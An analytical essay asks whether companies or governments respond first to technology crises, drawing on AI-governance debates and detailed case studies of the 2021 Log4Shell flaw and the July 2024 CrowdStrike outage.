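# Who responds first in a technology crisis: companies or governments

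## The claim and how to measure a response

Private companies make and run most of the software that hospitals, banks and government departments use, as well as the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sometimes one of these products fails dangerously, such as when attackers find a security hole, a faulty update stops it working, or an AI model starts giving answers its makers never intended. The company can often change the product within hours, while a legislature usually needs years to pass a law in response. This difference in speed underlies the common claim that private companies are the public's first line of defence in a technology crisis and that governments respond later.

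In its weak form, the claim is that the company that controls a product can usually change it before a government can act. The strong form adds that new public powers over technology are therefore less urgent. Speed alone does not support that conclusion, because a company able to act in an hour may not notice the harm, or may prefer not to act.

### Who argues what

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, clearly stated the weak form in a speech to a security conference, published as Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). He described technology companies as the internet's "first responders" because hostile states attack privately owned cables, data centres, laptops and phones. He asked governments to write binding rules against attacks on civilians and to create an independent body to investigate them, and he did not argue for the strong form.

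Even Smith's best example of corporate speed depends on a court's authority. Microsoft had found a state-linked group registering internet domains that imitated its trademarks. At Microsoft's request, a federal court issued orders and appointed a special master, an officer who could handle further requests quickly. After that, Microsoft could disrupt the group's use of a new fake domain within 24 hours, and it had taken down 60 domains by the time Smith spoke.

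In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) urge AI developers to prepare ways of limiting a model after release, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. Their version of the weak form holds only if the developer still controls access to the model and is willing to use that control, even though doing so can lose it money, damage its reputation and let a less cautious competitor get ahead.

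The strong form is harder to find without qualification. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, comes close, arguing that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI and that industry self-regulation is the answer to slow statutes. The essay draws on Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University. His *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) argues that Congress is slow and factional and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the federal agencies, so self-regulation will be a main part of American AI governance in the near term. Both writers still give the state a role. In the essay's version, Congress would give an industry body power to enforce its rules, much as FINRA, a private organisation under federal oversight, polices American securities firms. Gavoor describes how Congress could later write such arrangements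 into law.

Others reach the strong form without relying on corporate speed. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law, such as liability for harm and the law of contract and fraud, already covers new technology adequately, and that statutes aimed at one technology age badly. Its main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. A 1996 amendment extended the act to almost any computer on the internet, which let employers and prosecutors use it against workers who had only broken an office computer policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a House committee a similar list of existing government powers, including consumer-protection law, product-defect law and the authority to recall products.

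This is a good argument against hasty statutes. It applies less to the first days of a crisis, because most of the powers on Thierer's list work through lawsuits and penalties after the harm. The clearest exception is the power to order a recall.

Opponents of the strong form tend to accept that companies are fast but dispute what it infers from their speed. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that firms which profit from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks. Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that holds a model back for six months of testing may lose its lead to rivals that carry on, as Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* points out, whereas a common rule delays everyone equally. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, also opposes the strong form in *Why AI safety requires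 more than industry self-regulation* (2026). In an interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), he proposed addressing slow government with a faster regulator, probably a new agency.

In September 2026 OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in the newsletter AI Central. The newsletter was skeptical of the motive because large laboratories can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that such rules require, while smaller competitors may not be able to. Dickinson has the same worry about technology law in general, that established firms end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. A company's support for a regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is good.

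### The pacing problem

Much of the strong form's appeal comes from older legal writing on the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who co-edited a 2011 book on the subject, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Dickinson attributes the delay in the United States to the work required to issue a rule. An agency must produce layers of analysis, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits, and many agencies respond by making fewer rules. City Journal puts the lag at about 50 years for both electricity and aviation, but the aviation figure leaves out the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which brought pilots and aircraft under federal licensing decades earlier.

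Writers in this tradition usually recommend soft law (codes, standards and guidelines that no court enforces), but without much enthusiasm. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, calls it the "second-best option", and Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, adapts Churchill's joke about democracy to say that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for the others.

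Some legal scholars doubt the premise that law cannot keep up with technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, complains that this idea has "gone unchecked for decades". Fairfield (2021), in *Technology Law*, argues that law is itself a social technology, which people can redesign. Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that clever drafting will not keep a statute current and that the remedy lies in the institutions around it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in the US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Their count measures legislative activity, but not how long any one legislature took to respond to a particular failure.

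The dispute also largely fails to address who responds first in a crisis. Writers on the pacing problem compare law with technology, while claims about first responders concern companies and governments. People who make these claims often compare the hours a company takes to switch something off with the years a parliament takes to pass a statute. Because those are different tasks, it is fairer to compare a company's emergency fix with a government's emergency order.

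### What a government can do, and how fast

Advice is the quickest thing a government can offer. An agency can publish a warning or instructions within hours or days, because nobody has to obey them and officials need no new legal power. An order requires a particular company or group of offices to do something by a certain date. An official or court can issue one within days if a law already gives them the power. A general law binds everyone in a category from then on, and it usually takes years because legislators have to agree on both the problem and the remedy.

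Cisco's *Cybersecurity Roles and Responsibilities* describes a case in which the US government used an order and advice together. After private researchers exposed a state-sponsored campaign of password theft, which they named Sea Turtle, the government issued a binding directive to federal agencies and published practical advice for everybody else. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue such emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, but they do not bind private firms. Cisco, which sells security products, credits companies with detecting the attack quickly just after calling it impossible to detect, so its account is poor evidence on that point.

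Speed matters because a warning is only useful while there is still time to act on it. Suppose a warning comes *w* days before serious harm. An actor that needs *p* days to obtain the power to intervene and *u* days to use it can act in time only if *p* + *u* is no larger than *w*. With three weeks of warning, an agency that already has the power and needs three days to use it has 18 days to spare. A government that must first spend two years passing a law would act too late.

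*An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student's opinion essay in The Progressive, concludes that governments need legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system before a crisis begins. It also claims that no government body had any power to act, but a US order soon contradicted this by taking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

The same arithmetic is a problem for the strong form of the claim, because if legislation is slow, a legislature that may one day need an emergency power has to start early. Dickinson would reply that lawmakers who write rules early guess wrongly about where a technology is heading. That reply is stronger against detailed rules than against a bare power to order a halt, which requires far less guessing. But officials can misuse such a power, and Dickinson gives reasons to expect that some will.

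### Four times

Comparing responses requires a few terms. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability or other fault, but it works only on machines where somebody installs it. A mitigation is a temporary measure, such as switching off a feature, that blocks or weakens an attack until the patch is installed. A rollback returns a product to an earlier version, which helps if the latest version caused the problem but not if the earlier version has the same flaw.

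Four periods then describe an incident:

- Detection time runs from the start of the harm or fault to the moment someone able to act knows of it.
- Containment time runs from detection to the moment the harm stops spreading.
- Repair time runs from containment to the moment the owners have fixed the affected systems.
- Rule time runs from the incident to a binding general rule that answers it.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A company sells a remote-access program that customers install on their own servers, and every connection passes through a relay that the company runs. Attackers begin to use a vulnerability in the program and break into two servers an hour. Nobody able to act knows for nine days, and by then the attackers have 432 servers. A customer then reports odd logins to both the company and the national cyber agency. Five hours later, the company's engineers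 block the faulty feature at the relay, and the attack stops at 442 servers. The agency takes six days to issue an order, by which time the attackers would have reached 720 servers. The company contains the attack first and spares 278 servers.

The company does worse on repair. The attackers have left a hidden way back into every server they entered, and blocking the relay does not remove it. The company can publish a patch and cleaning instructions, but it cannot clean its customers' servers itself. Government departments own 42 of the servers, and the agency's order gives them 14 days, so all 42 are clean within 20 days of detection. Private firms own the other 400 and have no deadline. They clean four a day, so the last is clean after 100 days. The rule time is two and a half years, measured from the first break-in to the passage of a law that sets repair deadlines for everyone.

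Slow detection did the most damage in this example. With the same five-hour containment, a company that noticed after one day would have lost 58 servers instead of 442. That is why *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends that AI developers log and monitor continuously, and decide in advance the thresholds at which they will restrict a model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which a developer learns from investigative journalists that people are using its model to destabilise a small country. The company restores an old limit on how often customers can use the model, then spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its controls before lifting the limit again.

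The company in the server example was slow at repair because the copies were on other people's machines. AI models also differ in who controls the machines they run on. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose access someone still controls, and describe the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models. The weak form of the claim therefore fits hosted models much better than open-weight ones.

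### Why famous cases give no average

An average of the four times across well-known incidents, from the Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 to the Hugging Face breach of 2026, would mean very little. These incidents became famous largely because they were serious or went badly, while an engineer who finds a flaw on Monday and fixes it on Tuesday, before anyone has exploited it, usually leaves no public record. If companies quietly dealt with 970 out of 1,000 incidents within a day and bungled the other 30 in public, someone who studied only the public ones would conclude that companies always fail.

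The missing cases do not all favour the companies, though. They also include harm that nobody has detected and harm that a company has kept to itself. Even counts of known incidents are hard to interpret. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, which could reflect more failures, more reporting or both. Official records have gaps too. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise, concludes that organisations might report attacks sooner if the federal government shared information more widely and faster.

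Research on the subject has the same bias. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling et al., 2025) attributes weak American responses to the lack of a lead agency and uneven compliance by companies. Its case studies are SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, three of the most heavily reported cyberattacks of the decade. Such cases can show which parts of a response took the most time, and a single government order that takes effect within days can disprove the claim that governments never act quickly. But nobody has the record of ordinary incidents needed to measure how often they do.

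## Log4Shell, the software flaw disclosed in December 2021

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, free software that was part of millions of computer systems when the flaw became public in December 2021. No company owned Log4j, and nobody could update it remotely for everyone who used it. Log4Shell is therefore a hard case for the weak form of the claim, which depends on somebody controlling the product.

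### How a line of text could run an attacker's code

Log4j is a library, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs to keep a log, or running record, of what those programs do. An online shop might log every failed login, for example, along with the user name the visitor typed. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation, and anyone can download it for free.

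Log4j lets programmers put a placeholder in a log entry, which it replaces with a value it looks up, such as the name of the machine the program runs on. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked for a new type of placeholder and sent in the code for it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). (The board was a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated serious cyber incidents, beginning with Log4j.) The new placeholder could point to a directory server, a computer that stores records for other programs, and Log4j would fetch a record from it. The volunteers accepted the code.

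Log4j also acted on placeholders in text that came from strangers. An attacker could type a placeholder pointing to his server into the shop's login box. When the shop's program logged the text, Log4j would contact that server and load code from it, and the shop's computer would run the code. The attacker needed no password, and no user had to click on anything. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

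The website itself did not have to use Log4j, because a web server written in another programming language could pass the text to a program deeper in the system that used it. For that reason, CISA's emergency directive on Log4j, *ED 22-02* (2021), covers the databases and other systems behind a website as well as the website.

The flaw went unreported for more than eight years. Researchers showed at a security conference in 2016 how attackers could use this kind of lookup to run code of their choice. Apache's developers told the board that automated testing would not have caught the problem. The board concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review.

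### Why owners did not know they had it

Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, which other programmers had built into their own. By mid-December 2021 almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. A hospital could buy a records system that contained Log4j without anyone at the hospital, or even at the supplier, knowing. Apache could not warn the owners of such systems because it does not track who uses its software.

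The industry already had a proposed remedy for this, the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components much as a food label lists ingredients. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The lists often left out version numbers, and suppliers filled them in differently.

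Shah and Calderon (2021), in *How Cloudflare security responded to Log4j 2 vulnerability*, suggested that finding every copy of Log4j might be the hardest problem any company faced. Their employer, Cloudflare, filters internet traffic on its way to customers' websites. It found the copies in its own systems within hours because its staff could search its code in central repositories, an inventory that most organisations lacked. They found Log4j in three products and made all three safe less than two hours after opening a formal incident.

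### A private report, a leak and four fixes

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese cloud-computing company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. This was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker privately and publishing later. Apache decided it could not organise a period of secrecy because too many people used Log4j.

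Its developers also work in public, so anyone could watch them write the fix. They proposed changes on 29 and 30 November, added the fix to the code on 5 December and posted a trial version the next day without a security warning. On 9 December the Alibaba engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack there. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had discovered the flaw by studying the trial version, but could not confirm this.

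Apache received that email at 14:06 UTC. Nineteen minutes later, an anonymous researcher posted a link to working attack code on Twitter, which TechTarget and most other accounts treat as the moment of public disclosure. Graham-Cumming and Martinho reported in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* that Cloudflare recorded the first attempt to use the flaw nine minutes after the post.

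Cloudflare's records also contain a few earlier attempts, dated 1 December. A technology company told the board that the activity it saw that day looked like somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board searched classified and public information for any other use before 9 December and found none. Apache therefore learned of the flaw a week before the earliest known attempt to exploit it, but most of that advantage was gone by the time organisations running the software heard about the flaw.

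Apache brought its release forward and published the first fix, version 2.15.0, on 10 December. Researchers then examined Log4j closely and found more problems. Version 2.16.0 followed on 14 December because 2.15.0 still allowed attackers to run code in some circumstances. On 18 December, version 2.17.0 fixed a flaw that attackers could use to knock a system offline, and on 28 December, version 2.17.1 fixed another that attackers could use only if they had access to the logging settings. An administrator who followed every release updated Log4j four times in under three weeks.

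### The first month, side by side

Companies could not patch other people's copies of Log4j, so they mostly offered mitigations. Cloudflare offered firewall rules, which inspect incoming traffic and block requests that look like an attack. It set these rules to block by default, so customers who used its firewall were protected without having to do anything (Gabor and Bluehs, *CVE-2021-44228*). Google offered a similar rule to its cloud customers, but they had to switch it on themselves (Google Cloud, 2021).

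According to AWS's *Reported Apache Log4j Hotpatch Issues* (2022), Amazon's cloud business released a "hotpatch" on 12 December that disabled the dangerous lookup in running programs, giving administrators time to install the proper update.

The table measures time from the Twitter post at 14:25 UTC on 9 December. It uses hours where companies or agencies published a clock time and calendar days otherwise, with 10 December as day 1.

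| Time since disclosure | Volunteers and companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | Cloudflare's first firewall rule | |
| 21 hours | Cloudflare finishes protecting its own affected products | |
| Day 1 | Apache releases version 2.15.0 | CISA tells users to update and adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities; Germany's cybersecurity agency issues a warning |
| Day 2 | Google offers a firewall rule; Microsoft publishes guidance | CISA's director issues a national statement |
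| Day 3 | Amazon releases its hotpatch | |
| Day 4 | | CISA opens a guidance website and a public list of affected products |
| Day 5 | Apache releases version 2.16.0 | |
| Day 8 (193 hours) | | CISA issues its emergency directive |
| Day 9 | Apache releases version 2.17.0 | |
| Day 13 | | Agencies from five countries publish joint advice |
| Day 14 | | Federal civilian agencies must have updated, protected or disconnected affected systems |
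| Day 19 | Apache releases version 2.17.1 | Those agencies must have reported what they did |
| Day 26 | | The US Federal Trade Commission threatens legal action against careless companies |

The gap between the industry and government responses was much smaller than the usual contrast between companies acting in hours and governments in years. CISA published advice on the same day as Apache's first fix, although the advice mostly referred people to Apache.

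CISA's catalogue entry was also binding on federal civilian agencies. On 3 November, five weeks before the disclosure, CISA had ordered them to repair every flaw it added to the catalogue. When it added Log4j on day 1, they were therefore legally required to repair the flaw, by 24 December according to Duo's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive for Log4j Flaw*. In the warning-time formula, CISA already had its power when the crisis began and took about a day to use it.

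Cloudflare issued its first firewall rule 20 hours after the Twitter post, far longer than the nine minutes that attackers needed. A researcher had sent the company a report about one of its own websites within three hours of the post, 17 hours before the rule. Cloudflare's response was still fast by the standards of December 2021.

The mitigations were also imperfect. Cloudflare's *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (2021) describes an extra rule, off by default, that catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless traffic. The company needed the rule because attackers had begun disguising the malicious text within days. Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute two days later.

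Cloudflare also found that it was passing the danger on to customers through the records it sends them. These records of visits to customers' websites include text typed by strangers, and many customers read them with software that contains Log4j. Cloudflare had to offer a setting that altered the suspicious characters before the records left its systems.

In April 2022 Amazon announced that security researchers had found vulnerabilities in its hotpatch and that a corrected version was available. The hotpatch was a stopgap, and AWS (2021) had told customers from the start to install the updated library as well.

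### Who had to act

CISA's notice of the emergency directive is timestamped 10:52 am Washington time on 17 December (CISA, 2021). CISA issued the directive under a statute that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security give emergency orders to federal agencies, a power that another statute delegates to CISA's director. The directive does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

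By 5 pm on 23 December, each agency had to list its systems that accepted data from the internet and check them against CISA's list of affected products. It then had to update each affected product, apply an approved mitigation or take the product off its network. CISA also told agencies to assume that attackers had already broken into affected systems and to look for signs of intrusion. The directive gave agencies six days from the date of issue, although the Cyber Safety Review Board describes the deadline as two weeks.

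The catalogue had already set a deadline of 24 December, so the directive brought the date forward by only one day. Its main contribution was to deal with products whose makers had not yet issued an update. Agencies could disconnect these products but could not patch them, so even a binding government order depended on how quickly private suppliers released updates.

Obeying it took a lot of staff time. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j, about a year of full-time work for 16 people. Other organisations told the board that the effort had delayed important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities.

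Volunteers wrote the fix, and companies helped spread it. CISA coordinated the response and compelled federal agencies to act, but nobody could compel everyone else. Cloudflare, Google and Amazon gave their customers more time, but the fix reached most products only after each product's maker had issued an update and each owner had installed it. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers.

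CISA's coordination had some effect. It ran shared chat channels where large technology companies gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre helped it set up the public list of affected products. However, many organisations first heard about Log4j on Twitter, and some complained to the board that unverified posts appeared there before credible guidance did. Others struggled to find reliable instructions among the many alerts.

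The US government had some power to compel private companies. The directive applied to some of them because it covered systems that contractors operated for federal agencies. On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned that it would use its full legal authority under existing law against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j and similar flaws. CISA told the board of anecdotal reports that the warning had prompted companies worried about enforcement to do a lot of mitigation work.

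Those reports are thin evidence, and the FTC could punish a company only after the fact, which is also true of most of the existing powers that Thierer listed for Congress. But the threat took little effort, and the FTC could have made it weeks earlier. The board recommended that federal and state regulators use their own powers to enforce CISA's guidance, which would back CISA's expertise with penalties.

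Israel's National Cyber Directorate assigned dedicated staff to organisations that run critical infrastructure, rather than relying on advice or orders. The agency credited this with closing the vulnerability relatively quickly, but the board does not report any figures that would test that claim.

### How much of it anyone repaired

Nobody has counted all the machines that contained Log4j, so estimates of how many have been fixed rely on samples that companies collect for their own business. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components, publishes the longest series, a count of Log4j downloads from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries.

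In January 2022, nearly half of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives Sonatype's figures as 40% for 2022 and 13% almost three years after the disclosure. The share was still about 13% in 2025, or around 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, even though safe versions had been available for almost four years.

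Judged by downloads, repair was fairly quick at first and then stopped. But downloads are an imperfect measure of how many machines are affected. Automated systems that build software may fetch the same old version every day, so one neglected project can account for thousands of downloads, while a forgotten server that downloads nothing is not counted.

Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j, at 3,866 organisations, and found the original flaw in 2.8% of the applications, or a little over 1,000. ITPro's *Log4j* reported this under a headline about nearly 4,000 organisations still being vulnerable, but that number appears to include every organisation in the sample, whichever version of Log4j it used. Late in 2024 another company, Contrast Security, found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's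 *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. The two companies may have different customers and may have counted different versions as vulnerable, so the higher figure does not mean that the problem had got worse.

In Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*, the vulnerable share of 2025 downloads was 29% in India, 28% in China, 22% in Japan, 9% in the United States and 8% in both France and Brazil. CISA's directive is unlikely to explain much of these differences, because it did not bind ordinary American developers, and France and Brazil, where it did not apply, did slightly better than the United States.

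In Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025), Sonatype describes Log4Shell as an example of "corrosive risk", its term for flaws that persist because users do not move to versions that already fix them. Releasing a fix quickly does little to solve that problem. In July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board called the flaw endemic and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". The 2025 download figures are consistent with that prediction.

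### Fewer attacks than people feared

The board had expected to find serious damage but did not. When it finished its review, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation overall had been lower than many experts predicted. US intelligence agencies told the board that their own analysis did not contradict its account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board acknowledged that it had limited information about attacks. Many organisations did not record whether attackers had used Log4j against them, and victims could mostly choose whether to report a breach. In the CBS News report *Panel finds notorious Log4j internet bug did not lead to any "significant" attacks*, the board's chair, Robert Silvers, also points to the lack of a federal reporting requirement. Congress had voted to introduce one in March 2022, but it was not yet in force. Attempted attacks were also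 hard to count, because security researchers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems at the same time and defenders often could not tell them from criminals.

Two security executives quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* expanded on the objection. Thomas Pace of NetRise said that operators of industrial equipment rarely know what software it runs, so attacks may well have gone undetected. Dan Murphy of Invicti said that operators may not know how many copies of Log4j they have. Both companies sell security products, but the board's own findings support what the two executives said.

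One security company investigated several ransomware attacks that exploited the Log4j flaw between January and March 2022. According to IBM, Iranian attackers later entered a network through an unpatched server, stole credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

The low count is therefore weak evidence about who responds best. It could mean that the frantic work of December 2021 succeeded, in which case the volunteers, companies and agencies all deserve some credit. It could equally mean that attackers had easier options, or that victims never noticed the attacks.

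### China and the company that reported the flaw

Alibaba told Apache about the flaw on 24 November. The Chinese government told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba did not report it to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology until 13 December, four days after the flaw became public. From 22 December, Chinese and Western news outlets reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cyber threat information-sharing partnership for not reporting the flaw promptly.

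Rules that the Chinese government issued in July 2021 require companies to tell the ministry about vulnerabilities in their own products within two days. Alibaba used Log4j in its own products, so the board thought the rule would have applied and that Alibaba's report was 17 days late. The rule did not stop Alibaba from telling Apache on the same day it told the ministry. The trouble seems to have come from Alibaba's failure to tell the ministry on time.

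The board could not verify the reason for the suspension. When it asked, an official at the Chinese embassy in Washington read a statement that praised Alibaba for finding the flaw and said China encourages companies to notify software makers promptly. The statement did not mention a sanction, and the official would not answer further questions.

The board judged that the engineer had acted responsibly, and it feared that punishment would discourage others from doing the same. It also worried about what a government might do with early knowledge of a flaw. If Alibaba had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known about the Log4j flaw on 26 November, 13 days before the public and two weeks before anyone could install a fix. A reporting rule like this one can let a government learn of flaws much sooner, but a government that also breaks into foreign computers may use that time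 for more than defence.

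## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, could send new instructions to nearly every copy of its main product within minutes, which nobody could do for Log4j. On 19 July 2024, a mistake in one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some American emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers took more than a week to get their machines working again.

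CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, relies on a sensor, a program that customers install on their laptops, desktops and servers to watch for signs of an attack. The company's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 US states, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), the written evidence that one of its senior vice presidents gave to Congress. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there stops the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

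### A rule with one field too many

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon sensor's code in stages, first on its own computers, then to customers who had volunteered to get them early, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent updates to its detection rules, which describe the suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for, to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day. Because it treated the rules as data rather than code, it also skipped much of the testing that it did for code.

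In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in this feature. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases also had wildcards there, and the four rules it sent to customers in March and April worked normally.

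One of the two rules that CrowdStrike released on 19 July tested the value of a 21st field. An automated checker approved the rule because it matched a definition that allowed 21 fields. On customers' computers, however, the sensor had a list of only 20 values. When it tried to read a 21st, it read an invalid part of memory, and Windows crashed.

The checker could not have caught the mistake because the definition it relied on was wrong. Running the new rule on a few Windows machines would probably have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike had done this only for the first rule of this type, in March. It now tests every new rule this way.

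### Withdrawal in 78 minutes, repair in eleven days

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the update's release at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27. The update affected Windows machines that were online during those 78 minutes and ran the February version of the sensor or a later one. On average, it affected about 109,000 machines a minute. Neither of the company's reviews includes the time when staff first noticed the crashes, so the 78 minutes cover both detection and containment.

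CrowdStrike could stop the fault in 78 minutes only because every sensor regularly contacts the company's servers for new rules. The same connection had delivered the faulty rule and allowed it to crash 8.5 million computers in that time.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update by replacing the faulty file with a good one, which sensors could download as usual. This protected machines that were still running or had been switched off overnight. It did little for machines that had already crashed, because the bad file was still on their disks. When they restarted, Windows loaded the sensor early so that it could catch malicious software that starts before other programs. The sensor read the bad file and the machines crashed again, often before they had connected to the internet.

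Some machines connected in time to download the good file before crashing again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to improve the chance of this by restarting affected computers on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file by hand. Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. For servers rented from a cloud provider, engineers could detach the virtual disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file and reattach the disk to the original server.

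If all 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly 1,000 people. The 15 minutes is an assumption; at five minutes the total would be about 700,000 hours, and at half an hour about 4.3 million. These totals leave out travel. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a Mississippi congressman points out that rural workplaces could have waited days for the right technician. Meyers told him that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

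Some machines could be repaired without a visit. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and Meyers told the hearing that most of the recovery came after that. One method added the faulty file to Falcon's list of known bad files, which could fix a crashing machine if it had a strong network connection. CrowdStrike applied this to its ordinary American and European customers on 23 July, but customers on its separate government systems had to ask for it.

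By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level the week before the outage, and by 29 July it was at about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. Reaching that level took nearly eleven days from the withdrawal of the faulty update, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike had taken to withdraw it.

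These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. If CrowdStrike had 25 million Windows sensors (an invented figure), the 3% still missing on 24 July would be 750,000 machines, or about 9% of those that had crashed.

Eleven days is still short compared with the years that Log4Shell has lingered, because CrowdStrike knew who its customers were and crashed machines are easy to notice. A developer that rolls back a hosted AI model has less to repair because the model does not run on its customers' machines.

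### What the outage cost

The best available loss estimate is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, cited it at the hearing, along with Parametrix's estimate that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500. Parametrix modelled the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, rather than adding up reported losses. The estimate excludes smaller firms, public services and nearly all organisations outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was probably higher.

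A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, which implies an average loss of about $43 million. CrowdStrike counted more than twice that many Fortune 500 companies as customers. Some may have run Falcon on only a few Windows machines, or had most of those machines switched off at the time, but the gap is a reason to treat the estimate as rough.

Repair labour was probably a small part of the loss. At an assumed $50 an hour, 2.1 million hours would cost about $106 million worldwide, or 2% of the loss Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone. Most of the loss came from cancelled flights and businesses that could not trade while they waited for repairs. The loss therefore depended on how long repairs took as well as how many machines crashed.

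### The first week

Early reports often blamed Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service had suffered a separate outage the day before, as the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) explains. Microsoft had not made the faulty update, but it did much of the work to help customers recover. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published on 20 July, Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. By then the company had assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, published repair scripts and begun sharing information with Amazon and Google, whose clouds also run Windows. By 21 July it had released a tool that started a crashed computer from a USB drive and repaired it.

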